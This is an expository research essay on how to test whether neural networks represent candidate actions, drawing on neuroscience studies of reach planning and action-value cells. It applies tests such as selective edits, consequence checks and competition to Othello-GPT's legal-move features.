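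Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, raised a different problem. Studies that found two plans had recorded cells with single electrodes and averaged over many trials to reduce noise. Suppose a monkey plans to reach right on 75% of trials and left on the other 25%, never both at once. On average, the cells for each direction will be more active than usual, as if every trial had contained two plans. The original experiment had included an analysis to rule out guessing, but Dekleva and colleagues showed in simulations that it works only if the monkey guesses each direction equally often.

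To avoid averaging over trials, researchers recorded more than 100 neurons at once in each of two monkeys. They compared the combined activity on each two-target trial with the patterns seen when there was only one target, and scored it from 0 (close to one plan at most) to 1 (close to both). In simulations of a brain holding two plans, at least 84% of scores were above 0.2. In the actual two-target recordings, only 6% were above 0.2 for one monkey and 3% for the other. Yet when the researchers averaged the same recordings over trials, two plans seemed to appear.

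This doesn't quite refute the earlier result, because the newer task required no memorization and put little time pressure on the monkeys, so they may have used a simpler strategy. Behaviour also gives some evidence of parallel plans. In *Action plan co-optimization reveals the parallel encoding of competing reach movements* (Gallivan, Barton and colleagues, 2015), participants started reaching only after a cue picked out one of two targets. Their reaches still included components of the movement that the other target would have required. Gallivan and colleagues argue that this can happen only if both movements were fully specified in advance. Dekleva and colleagues are wary of inferring neural plans from movements, because a reach that starts out between two targets may come from a single compromise plan.

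Researchers who study artificial networks can record every activation on every run without noise, so they can see what a network represents in a single position without averaging. But a probe's score is an average over positions. Detecting move A in many positions and move B in many others is no evidence that the network ever represents both in the same position. Researchers should therefore look for both moves in the same position and at the same layer. In a recurrent network, they should also look for options that appear one after another, because a network that evaluates one plan, drops it and tries a second is still searching.

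Game records don't label the moves that a network considered and rejected, so a researcher can train a probe on the chosen moves and test whether, in new positions, it also responds to moves the network doesn't play. These responses could be probe errors. They are more likely to reflect represented candidates if they are stronger for plausible alternatives than for other legal moves, and if removing the activation behind a response lowers that move's logit.

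### One threat, two replies

Because a threat feature doesn't specify a reply, a researcher could build pairs of positions that contain the same threat but favour different replies. This test is an inference from the definitions. Cisek and Kalaska describe a similar design in which monkeys saw a single target before they knew whether to look at it or reach for it. Cells in both an eye-movement area and an arm-movement area became active. Once the monkey chose a movement or received an instruction, activity was stronger in the area for that movement, although the target had not changed.

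In chess, the threat might be a black pawn on g4 that attacks a white knight on f3. Suppose the knight has two good squares, d4 and e5. The researcher makes one version of the position with another black pawn on d6, where it covers e5, and a second version with that pawn on c5, where it covers d4. A feature for the threat to the knight should be equally active in both versions, but a candidate representation of knight to e5 should differ from one of knight to d4. A third version in which both squares are safe also helps, because a network that compares the two moves should then represent both.

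The monkeys could respond differently to the same display, but a network in the same state always produces the same activations. The researcher therefore has to change the board to change the preferred reply, and an activation that represents the board change can be mistaken for one that represents the reply. In this example, an activation that separates the two versions may represent only that a pawn covers e5.

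The remedy is to use many pairs in which e5 becomes a bad square for different reasons, such as a pawn in one, a bishop in another, and a piece the knight has to keep defending in a third. A pattern for knight to e5 should be recognizable in all of them. A commitment signal would also be recognizable whenever the network plays the move, so the test is most informative at layers where the choice of reply isn't yet fixed, and for the reply the network doesn't end up playing.

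### Editing one option

Bush and colleagues' interventions provide the first half of the selective-edit test. Their probe has a separate list of weights w for each class, such as "the agent will push a box left from this square". To insert that plan, they added the list to the activations h at the square:

h′ = h + w.

The researchers then checked whether the agent followed the inserted plan. As a control, they repeated the edits with vectors from randomly initialized probes, scaled to about the same size as the originals. If these had worked equally well, the original effect might have come from disturbing the agent rather than from the content of the plan.

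The other half of the test, which is an inference, checks that the edit leaves the network's description of the current situation unchanged. After inserting knight to g6, for example, the researcher would use probes on later layers to read where the pieces stand, which pieces are under attack and which moves are legal. Probes on earlier layers would be useless because the edit can't affect those layers within a single pass. If the activation were a threat feature, the edit should change these probes' readings and shift the logits of many moves, including those that defend the threatened piece or capture its attacker. If it were a candidate, the logit for knight to g6 should change most, and any change in the other logits should come from the comparison with it.

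Some changes in the later layers are compatible with the network representing a candidate move. A network that evaluates knight to g6 may predict that a black pawn will capture there, so inserting the move may produce signs of a pawn on that square. The researcher needs to distinguish the current board from the board as it would be after those moves. The probes may also miss a real change in the description if the network stores a property in a form they can't read.

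A bigger weakness is that commitment signals also pass the test. An activation that only raises the logit for knight to g6 will affect that one move and leave the description of the board intact. A legal-move feature could also pass if the network uses it only to permit or block that move.

A researcher can test whether an activation is a candidate or a commitment signal by inserting it in some positions where the corresponding move is bad and others where that move is good. If the activation is a candidate, later layers should evaluate the move and reject it where it is bad, so its logit should rise much less there than where it is good. A commitment signal should raise the logit in both cases. The comparison only works with moderate edits, since a large enough edit may override any evaluation. It also needs the positions where the move is good, because without them an edit that had no effect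 anywhere would look like a rejected candidate.

### Following the consequences

In the running chess puzzle, knight to g6 wins because a rook can then give mate on h4. If the researcher adds a black bishop that covers h4, the knight move is still legal but no longer leads to mate. A feature that marks the move as legal should stay the same, but the network's evaluation of the move should fall. This test is based on the second of Bush and colleagues' conditions, evaluation.

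An activation that stays the same when the move is spoiled can still represent a candidate, because the network may keep the move's score somewhere else. The researcher then has to find the score and show that it belongs to that move. An activation can also fall without being an evaluation, for example if it represents "h4 is safe for White". The test is therefore better if the researcher spoils the move in several unrelated ways, such as covering h4, pinning the rook or giving Black's king an escape square. A feature for the safety of h4 should respond only to the first change, but an evaluation should respond to all of them.

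It is harder to rule out that the activation tracks how likely the network is to play the move. A dispute in neuroscience shows how easily researchers can confuse this likelihood with an evaluation of the move. Many studies had reported that cells in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, represent action values, the reward an animal expects from each available action. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) argued that none of these studies had ruled out two alternative explanations.

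In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the chance of reward for each action changes from one block of trials to the next. Researchers can't observe the values that the animal assigns, so they estimate them with a learning model. After each trial, the model updates the value Q of the chosen action:

Q(t+1) = Q(t) + α(R(t) − Q(t)).

R is 1 if the animal got a reward and 0 if it didn't, and α sets the speed of learning. When α is 0.1, for example, a reward raises a value of 0.5 to 0.55. The value of the other action stays the same. The model then gives the probability of choosing action 1 as

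1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q₁ − Q₂))),

where β sets how strongly the difference in values affects the choice. The standard analysis counted a cell as an action-value cell if its firing correlated significantly with exactly one of the two values.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this analysis to simulated cells. It classified 42% of the cells built to encode an action value as action-value cells, but also 42% of cells whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. Chance would have produced slightly under 10%. These false positives arose because the analysis treated each trial as independent evidence, although two slowly changing quantities often rise or fall together by coincidence. Doubling the number of blocks didn't help. The researchers also paired real cells with action values from unrelated simulations, and 36% of cells from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory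 cortex of anaesthetized rats passed as action-value cells.

One proposed remedy requires a cell's activity to correlate more strongly with the action values from its own session than with those from other sessions. In one set of recordings from rats, this reduced the share of cells classified as action-value cells from 32% to 3.6%. The stricter test also missed more genuine cases, detecting only 29% of the simulated action-value cells.

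The other problem remains even without drift. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that never computes action values and instead adjusts its probability of choosing each action after every reward. They gave it cells that encode this probability, which is the policy. The standard analysis classified 38% of them as action-value cells. The policy rises with the estimated value of one action and falls with that of the other, so these cells should correlate with both. But firing is noisy, and often only one correlation was significant. The analysis then treated the weaker one as zero. Adding the learner's choice to the analysis only reduced the misclassified share to 36%.

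The policy depends on the difference between the two action values, so changing both values by the same amount separates it from them. Suppose they rise from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.5. The difference stays at 0.2 and, with β at 2.5, the probability of choosing the first action stays at 62%. The activity of a cell that encodes either value should change, while that of a policy cell should not. The new analysis required a cell's activity to correlate with both the sum and the difference of the reward probabilities, in an experiment that mixed those probabilities at random across trials. It detected action values in 32% of the simulated action-value cells, 5% of the policy cells and 0.2% of the randomly drifting cells.

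Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalyzing their own recordings from rats and monkeys. They argued that comparing sessions can be too strict when all sessions have a similar block structure, because action values are then similar across sessions. Even under that test, they found more action-value cells than expected by chance in several areas of the rat brain, including parts of the striatum. Most of these cells also responded to the sum of the values, their difference or both. The share that responded to action value alone was zero in some areas and at most 23% in any area. The reply makes a good case that drift doesn't explain everything, but it also suggests that pure action-value cells are uncommon.

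Both problems can affect work on artificial networks. One arises because consecutive positions in a game resemble each other, so activations and labels may drift together over an episode. Researchers should test probes on separate episodes, as Bush and colleagues did, and can also check whether activations predict labels from unrelated games. The other is probably more common, because in a strong network an activation that tracks a move's probability will also tend to track its value.

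The sum-and-difference method suggests a way to separate an activation that evaluates one move from an activation that represents how well White is doing overall. If a researcher changes a position so that two of White's moves improve by the same amount, the moves' relative probabilities should stay about the same, and both activations should rise. A second change that improves only the other move can help tell the activations apart. It should raise the one that represents White's overall position without affecting the one that evaluates the first move, at least at layers where the network has not yet begun to compare the two moves.

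Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein think these errors went unnoticed because researchers didn't make their alternative hypotheses explicit. A cell whose activity depends on the task does not necessarily encode an action value, because it could encode many other things that matter to the task. They add that no analysis can exclude every alternative. Both points also apply to activations in neural networks, so researchers who claim to have found a candidate action should specify which state features and policy signals they considered and how the evidence excludes them.

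### Competition between options

If options compete before the network chooses, strengthening one should weaken the others. In models of the premotor cortex that Cisek and Kalaska describe, cells that prefer similar directions excite each other and cells that prefer different directions inhibit each other, so the reach with the most support gradually suppresses the alternatives. The equivalent test in an artificial network would be to strengthen the pattern for move A at one layer and see whether the pattern for move B weakens at later layers.

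Tests should measure the patterns or logits rather than the final probabilities, because probabilities sum to one and raising one lowers the others. Suppose three moves, A, B and C, each have a probability of a third. Raising A's logit by 0.7 increases its probability to about a half and lowers B's and C's to about a quarter each, although nothing else about B or C has changed. Many networks also rescale their activations at each layer, so a large increase in one pattern can shrink all the others slightly.

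Descriptions of a state can compete with each other, just as candidate actions can. For example, a network may learn that a square can't be both safe and under attack, so evidence for one suppresses the other. Cisek and Kalaska note that their models of action selection are functionally equivalent to a standard model of visual attention, in which targets compete for processing. Suppression alone therefore can't show whether the competing representations are of actions or objects.

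A more specific prediction is that moves should compete when they are alternatives. White can play only one move at a time, so knight to g6 should compete with a queen check. But knight to g6 and the later rook move to h4 belong to the same line, so strengthening one might well strengthen the other. General rescaling would instead weaken both the queen check and the rook move. This prediction is an inference, and testing it requires already having a pattern for each of the three moves.

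If candidate actions don't suppress one another, that is only weak evidence against search. A network could score each candidate separately and compare them only at the output stage, and it would still be producing several options, evaluating them and selecting one.

### A shared format

A search that evaluates many options is simpler if they all have the same format, because the same later computation can then handle each one. Bush and colleagues assume something like this when they use the same probe weights for every square, which requires "push left" to correspond to the same direction in the activations wherever the box is. A researcher could test this by training a probe on half of the board and applying it to the other half. In a stronger test, the researcher would identify how later layers read one option's score, then check whether they read the scores of options left out of that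 analysis in the same way.

A shared format for options can also affect behaviour. In experiments that Cisek and Kalaska review, people had to choose quickly between two possible targets. When the targets were close together, people first moved towards a point between them and then veered towards one. When the targets were far apart, they picked one at random and moved straight to it. Cisek and Kalaska explain this by proposing that a single population of cells encodes the directions of both options, so similar movements can blend. If the options were encoded only as abstract labels, such as "option A" and "option B", we would not expect the distance between targets to matter. Similarly, inserting two similar options into a neural network might interfere with its choice more than inserting two very different ones.

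But state features often share a format too. DRC is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every square. A feature for "there is a wall here" will therefore look much the same across the board, and so will any plan. Legal-move features may also follow a common pattern, since a knight moves by the same rules on every square. In a transformer such as Leela's network, the activations for each square pass through the same weights within a layer, which has a similar effect.

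A represented candidate action could also fail the test, because search does not by definition require a single evaluator. A network might learn separate machinery for castling, captures and quiet moves, and the patterns for these options could then have little in common even if the network compares them. A shared format is stronger evidence when it links options that the architecture treats differently, such as a capture by a pawn and a long move by a queen, and when later layers demonstrably use it to score both.

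## How Othello-GPT works out which moves are legal

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers understand its activations better than those of most networks because they have traced much of the computation that turns a game's moves into a representation of the board, and then into the logit of each legal move.

### The game and the training data

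In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal if it places a disc on an empty square and traps at least one opposing disc. Discs are trapped when they form an unbroken line, along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

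The trapped line can run in any of eight directions and contain one to six discs. The 60 squares outside the centre have 960 such patterns that fit on the board, an average of 16 per square, and a move is legal if at least one of its square's patterns is present.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or a view of the board, and learned to predict the next square. It has eight layers, usually numbered 0 to 7. Leela's network keeps a list of numbers for each square, but Othello-GPT keeps a list of 512 numbers for each move played so far. Its attention can carry information only from earlier moves to later ones.

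The random games determine what a perfect output looks like. Training penalizes the network by −log p(a), where a is the move that actually came next. If there are K legal moves and each is equally likely, the average penalty is

−(1/K) Σ log p(a),

where the sum runs over the legal moves. This is lowest when every legal move gets a probability of 1/K. In a position with eight legal moves, each should get 12.5% and every other square should get nothing. The network gains nothing by preferring a strong move to a weak one, so its ideal policy depends only on the rules.

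Li and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was illegal in only 0.01% of positions from new games, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because a second network, trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) scored how a similar network spread its probability over moves, on a scale where 1 is a perfectly even spread over the legal moves and 0 is an even spread over all moves. The network scored 0.995.

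### From a list of moves to a board

Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not linearly.

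A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the board state is represented linearly if each disc is labelled "mine" when it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" when it belongs to the opponent. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty classified 91% of squares correctly at layer 0 and at least 99% from layer 4 onwards. Earlier linear probes had failed with the labels "black" and "white" because a disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives the right colour in every case.

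Nanda and colleagues then checked that the network uses this board. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N top-ranked moves. Over 1,000 test cases, the network made an average of 0.10 errors with the edit and 2.72 without it.

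In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the board probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, no better than chance, compared with 99.4% for the original. So the network seems to have no second linear copy of the board at that layer, which makes ablations of the board easier to interpret.

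Othello-GPT has to reconstruct each board position from the list of moves within a few layers. It can't update its previous board after each move, as a person would, because a board completed at layer 5 after move 19 isn't available to the earlier layers that work out the board after move 20.

Finding empty squares is easy, since a square outside the centre is empty unless somebody has played there. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy as soon as the first attention component had gathered the earlier moves. Ownership is harder because discs change colour, sometimes repeatedly. Some parts of the attention gather only the current player's moves and others only the opponent's. The network also has a direction for each square that marks whether its disc has just flipped.

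Singh and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 1 that earlier researchers had found to follow a local rule. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is usually a good guess, because the disc on A4 most likely trapped discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the rule doesn't take into account who owned B4 and C4 before the move, so it is sometimes wrong and other parts of the network have to correct it. Zhang (2026) notes in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* that the researchers who found such rules called the whole computation "a bag of heuristics".

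Together, these local rules produce an accurate board, which changes as the rules of Othello require. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, collected 1,000 positions in which a move flipped exactly one disc, and compared each move with another legal move that left that disc alone. Their probe's score for "mine" against "yours" on that disc's square differed by 14 logits on average between the two moves.

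Othello-GPT also represents the board in a format shared across squares. A standard linear probe learns 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), Cao and colleagues instead trained a probe that combines a vector for the square with a vector for its state. It classified 99.2% of squares correctly, compared with 99.4% for the standard probe, which has nearly twice as many weights. Features that only describe the board can therefore share a format.

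The format doesn't depend on what the squares are called, either. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on ordinary Othello mixed with a version in which every square had a scrambled name. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. Rotating one set to best match the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 when the same procedure was applied to shuffled directions.

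### From a diagonal to a logit

The second component of each layer contains 2,048 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, applies a fixed function that brings negative values close to zero, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the 512 numbers. Some neurons in layers 5 and 6 use the represented board to detect patterns that make a move legal.

Singh and colleagues give the example of C0, D1 and E2, three neighbouring squares on a diagonal (they number squares from 0). Placing a disc on C0 traps the disc on D1 if C0 is empty, D1 holds an opposing disc and E2 holds one of the player's own. A neuron could detect this arrangement with weights that line up with the activation directions for "C0 is empty", "D1 is yours" and "E2 is mine".

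Suppose, for illustration, that each true condition adds 1 to the neuron's weighted sum, each false condition adds 0, and the neuron has a constant of −2. When all three conditions hold, the sum is 1, and Othello-GPT's activation function turns this into an activation of about 0.84. If the disc on E2 belongs to the opponent, the sum and the activation are both 0. The neuron therefore responds to the combination of conditions rather than to any one square.

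The neuron then adds a times v to the list, where a is its activation and v is its output vector. The network computes the logit for C0 by comparing the final list with a vector u for that square. If we leave aside later layers and the rescaling before the output, the neuron changes the logit by

Δz = a (u · v).

If u · v is 2, the diagonal raises the logit for C0 by about 1.7. Other neurons may respond to the same diagonal and raise the logit further.

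A move on C0 could also be legal along a row, and neurons for the row would then add to the same logit. But the ideal output gives a move the same probability whether it is legal along one line or three, so the network has to equalize these sums. Singh and colleagues excluded layer 7 from some of their tests because it appears to perform a final clean-up of the output, which may include equalizing the sums.

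A single neuron of this kind usually tracks only some of the ways a move can be legal. The contributions of several such neurons add up to a legal-move feature, which is active whenever the move is legal along any line. Whether any of these activations also represent candidate actions is a separate question.

### How many neurons follow short rules

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons with decision trees. A decision tree predicts a neuron's activation from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is D1 yours?" and then "Is C0 empty?". The questions could be about the state of each square, the last move or which discs had just flipped. They limited each prediction to at most four questions and fitted the trees to 6,000 games.

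In layer 5, just under half of the neurons (913 of 2,048) had trees that explained more than 70% of the variation in their activation. Some of the other neurons may follow rules that are too long for the trees, since a line of three opposing discs already involves five conditions: an empty square, three of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own. Others probably take part in computations spread over many neurons.

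A good fit shows only that a neuron's activation follows the board. To test whether these neurons affect the network's predictions, Singh and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activations, accuracy fell sharply, especially for layers 5 and 6.

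A more specific experiment tested whether a neuron for one line affects a move only when that line makes it legal. For each of the 60 squares, the researchers chose two three-square patterns that would make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly chose one as the target and used the other as a control. They used the trees to find neurons that respond to the target pattern, set those neurons to zero, and measured the effect in positions that contained only one of the two patterns.

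The results were clearest for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block:

| Effect on the move after the ablation | Target pattern present | Control pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average drop in probability, in percentage points | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Cases where probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34% | 7.9% |
| Cases where probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.8% |

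The neurons therefore contribute to the move through the pattern that their trees describe, but they are less specific to that pattern than they appear on the strictest measure. Near-total loss of the move's probability was ten times as common with the target pattern, but the average drop in logit was only 2.7 times as large. The control moves' logits probably fell because many of the ablated neurons respond to several patterns. In about two-thirds of target cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also support it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they are missing some of the mechanisms.

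The choice of measure matters because Othello-GPT spreads probability evenly over legal moves. In one example, ablation reduced the logit for D1 from 8.56 to 4.05, which cut its odds against an unaffected legal move about ninetyfold. But D1 still ranked above the illegal moves, which had logits of around 2.2, so a test that only checked for illegal moves among the top choices would have found no damage. Accuracy on that test was still 99.8% after the ablations described above.

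### Shortcuts late in the game

In the account so far, the network computes the board first and then the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this order by finding the earliest layer at which their probes classified all 64 squares correctly and the earliest at which the network's top-ranked moves were exactly the legal ones. In the first half of the game, the board was usually correct at an earlier layer than the moves. From around move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the whole board, and this became more common as the game went on.

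Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are likely to be legal, so the network may be able to use simpler clues, such as whether the opponent's discs surround an empty square. Editing the represented board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler clues.

Zhang studied a smaller network that plays on a six-by-six board and was also trained only on random legal games. When Zhang took the network's top-ranked moves, up to the number of legal moves available, 99.62% were legal. Linear probes that classified squares as mine, yours or empty were 79% accurate at layer 0 and 98% at layer 4, while probes for black and white reached only about 75%. More than one network therefore represents the board in the form that Nanda and colleagues found.

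To avoid neurons with mixed meanings, Zhang replaced each layer's neurons with a dictionary of 8,192 features, only a few of which are active at a time. For 58% of the features in layer 0, simple rules predicted almost perfectly when each would be active. Many of these rules were as basic as "nobody has played on square 19 yet". In layer 5, the network's last, simple rules worked this well for only 1.8% of the features.

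The two studies set very different standards, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that rule-based neurons in the larger network cluster in layers 5 and 6. Zhang counted a feature only if its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false activations, was above 0.99. With a threshold of 0.90, 71% of the features in the last layer qualify, though many need long and complicated trees. The last layer of Zhang's network also corresponds more closely to layer 7 of Othello-GPT than to layers 5 and 6, and short rules describe layer 7 poorly too.

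Zhang's interventions show how the represented board leads to particular moves. In one position, Zhang zeroed nine layer-4 features that tracked an opposing disc on a certain square. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%, and zeroing an unrelated feature had no such effect. But the probability of moves that were legal only because of the disc fell slightly, from 25.7% to 21.8%, so the edit removed only part of the network's information about it. All of Zhang's interventions come from a single game, so they are useful illustrations but weak evidence about how often the network works this way.

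One of them also shows that a local rule can make the model's predictions worse. Early in the game, a layer-1 feature that combined several facts about the board and earlier moves contributed to an illegal prediction. When Zhang removed the feature, the total probability of legal moves rose from 75% to 91%.

### Moves just played and moves still available

Cao and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a move is legal. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square where it traps nothing, and making a move legal only for the opponent. A probe on the layer-5 activations separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

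The probes in these results detect whether the move just entered was legal. The researchers took a position from a real game and entered either the move that was actually played or an illegal substitute, so the sequences differed only in their last move. They then read the activations at that move. A legal-move feature marks a move that is permitted next, so these results are not evidence that layer 5 marks the moves available to the player.

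The two kinds of information could have different origins. Every legal move flips at least one disc, and the network represents which discs have just flipped. A probe could therefore identify many illegal moves from the absence of flipped discs, even if the network had not represented beforehand that those moves were illegal. This explanation is an inference, and Cao and colleagues leave causal tests of their probes to later work. Their other method flags a move when the activations change less than usual from one move to the next, so it also applies only to moves already entered.

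To train a probe for available moves, a researcher would label each activation with the squares where the next player can legally move. The network's output weights are such a probe by design, because they turn the final activations into a score for every square. In earlier layers, the best evidence that the network represents available moves comes from the pattern neurons and their ablations.

Cao and colleagues also measured how often the network completes a whole game without an illegal move. They generated 1,000 games by sampling each move from the network's probabilities, and 885 contained no illegal move, which corresponds to about one error in 500 moves. This rate is higher than the 0.01% for top-ranked moves because sampling occasionally picks an illegal move to which the network assigns a small probability.

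### Boards that share their legal moves

Many different boards have the same legal moves. For example, changing the colour of a disc deep inside a block of other discs may not affect any line that ends in an empty square. A network that only had to predict the next move could ignore that disc's colour.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello treat different boards alike when they have the same legal moves. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a copy of the network further on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels, then checked how often the copies gave the same answer for two different boards. A score of 1 means the copies agreed no more often than chance, as expected if the network distinguishes the boards, and 0 means they always agreed. A transformer scored 0.458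 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different ones, so it was more likely to confuse boards that allow the same moves.

In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks further to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes, but their legal moves often matched those of the true board exactly. The researchers write that the network recovers "enough of" the board to compute the legal moves. The detailed results come from Mamba, which is not a transformer, so the random-label test is more direct evidence about transformers. That test used only openings of up to ten moves. It also measured how a network learns a new task, which may differ from what its activations contain.

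These findings are compatible with the high accuracy of the board probes, because that accuracy is averaged over individual squares. If mistakes on different squares were independent, a probe with 99.4% accuracy per square would get the whole board right only about two-thirds of the time. Mistakes could also be concentrated on squares that don't affect which moves are legal.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) studied a six-layer network of their own. They called an occupied square useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. Linear probes read useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. But the probes still read useless squares better than chance, which raises the question of why the network learns them.

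Rofin and colleagues answered this question by splitting the training signal at each position into three parts: the signal from predicting the next move, from later predictions that use the activations at this position, and from training the same weights at other positions. They then retrained the network and measured how much each part contributed to its representation of the board. Predicting the next move helped the network represent squares that affect which moves are currently legal, but had no detectable effect on squares that don't. The other two parts helped it learn both kinds of square. This makes sense in Othello, because a disc that affects no legal move now may determine which moves are legal a few turns later.

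## Whether Othello-GPT's legal-move features stand for options

If eight moves are legal in an Othello position, eight of Othello-GPT's legal-move features are active at once. Each raises the logit of its own square, but only one of the eight moves can be played next. The features look much like a set of options to choose from, but whether they are depends on how the rest of the network uses them.

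### The six tests applied

Legal-move features pass the first part of the test for rejected options, since they are active in layers 5 and 6, before the output, and most of them represent moves that are never played. But the test also requires the network to suppress some of the candidates, and it has not suppressed any legal move by the time it produces its output. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that legal moves all had log probabilities of about −2 (roughly 14% each), while illegal moves had about −11 (roughly 0.002% each).

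The test with matched positions is hard to run on Othello-GPT, because it needs positions that favour different replies and the model doesn't favour any. Its legal-move features do differ from one reply to another. A represented candidate should also be recognizable whatever makes the move attractive, and the closest test of this in Othello-GPT is to vary the line that makes a move legal. In the ablations by Singh and colleagues, neurons for one line contributed much less to a move when a different line made it legal, so many of these neurons seem closer to "this diagonal would trap a disc" than to "a move on C0". The neurons for C0 mainly share their effect on its logit.

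The selective edit gives better evidence that the features stand for options, since ablating the neurons behind a move lowers that move's logit in particular. Singh and colleagues didn't report whether the later layers still represent the board correctly after the ablation. Even if they do, a feature that only marks a move as legal would pass this test too.

A stricter version of the test inserts a move and looks for signs that later layers reject it. Nanda's edits to the represented board come close to this. When an edit made a new move legal, its logit usually stayed a little below those of the moves that had been legal all along. For example, a rise in log probability from −11 to −4 would leave the move at about 2% instead of 14%. Later layers might have partly rejected the new move, but Nanda offers less interesting explanations: the edits were crude, the network probably computes the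 board over several layers, and it was trained with dropout, which switches off random activations and so tends to produce backup copies. Even if later layers did reject the move, the rejection would be based on its legality rather than its quality.

The consequences test provides the clearest evidence against the view that Othello-GPT's legal-move features stand for options. A disc in a corner can never change colour, so good players take corners when they can and avoid moves that give one away. Othello-GPT should assign the same probability to both kinds of move, and the nearly equal log probabilities suggest that it does.

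*How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a small number of active features, and found features in Othello-GPT related to the stability of discs. A stable disc is one that can no longer be flipped. Although players value stable discs because they count at the end of the game, stability is a property of a disc already on the board, so a feature for it isn't a score for a possible move. A network that only predicts legal moves may have a different use for stability, since a disc that can't change colour is easier to keep track of. The paper leaves for later work the questions of which features influence the choice of move and whether any match known strategies.

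As for competition, the output formula makes it unnecessary. If all K legal moves have the same logit c and every illegal logit is far lower, each legal move gets a probability of

exp(c) / (K exp(c)) = 1/K,

whatever c is. The network doesn't have to count the legal moves or compare them. It only has to bring the logit of each one to the same level, and the evidence about that one square is enough for this.

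Nanda noticed that the neurons in the last layer seemed to suppress one move's logit, and that they suppressed it less when Nanda patched an activation elsewhere in the network. This looks more like levelling than competition, because it would bring a high logit back towards the others, whereas competition would put the option with the most support further ahead. Neither Nanda nor Singh and colleagues tested for competition directly.

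Othello-GPT represents the board in the same format across squares, but there is little evidence that its legal-move features also share a format. Singh and colleagues looked for neurons one square at a time, and their ablations were less specific for the 12 squares around the centre. Near-total loss of a move's probability was four times as common for the target pattern as for the control across all 60 squares, and ten times as common when they left out the central squares. They suggest that the central squares share more of their machinery. This is some evidence of sharing, but the only later computation known to treat all the moves alike is the formula that turns logits into probabilities.

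### The no-choice argument

The failures on consequences and competition are what we would expect from the way Othello-GPT was trained. One can turn this into an argument that its legal-move features are not candidate representations:

1. The training target gives every legal move the same probability.
2. A sampling procedure outside the network draws the move.
3. So no part of the network needs to choose between legal moves.
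4. A candidate representation requires an evaluation inside the network that affects the action's probability.
5. So the legal-move features are not candidate representations.

The first premise is open to question. Li and colleagues write that they made their random games by uniformly sampling leaves of the game tree, where each leaf is the end of a complete game. Taken literally, this would favour moves that leave more ways for the game to continue. A move that led to 300 complete games would appear three times as often as an alternative that led to 100. The network would then benefit from estimating how many complete games could follow each move, which would be a kind of look-ahead.

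They probably didn't mean this literally, since the game tree is too large for anyone to list its leaves. Nanda says the games were generated by choosing uniformly among the legal moves at each turn. Cao and colleagues checked this for a separate collection of about a million random games. They grouped the games by their first five moves and compared the next moves with an even split. No group of at least 400 games differed significantly from an even split. However, only 10.8% of the games in this collection open with E6, although symmetry requires 25%, because the file is in alphabetical order and stops at a size limit. Accidents like this can give a network slight preferences unrelated to strategy.

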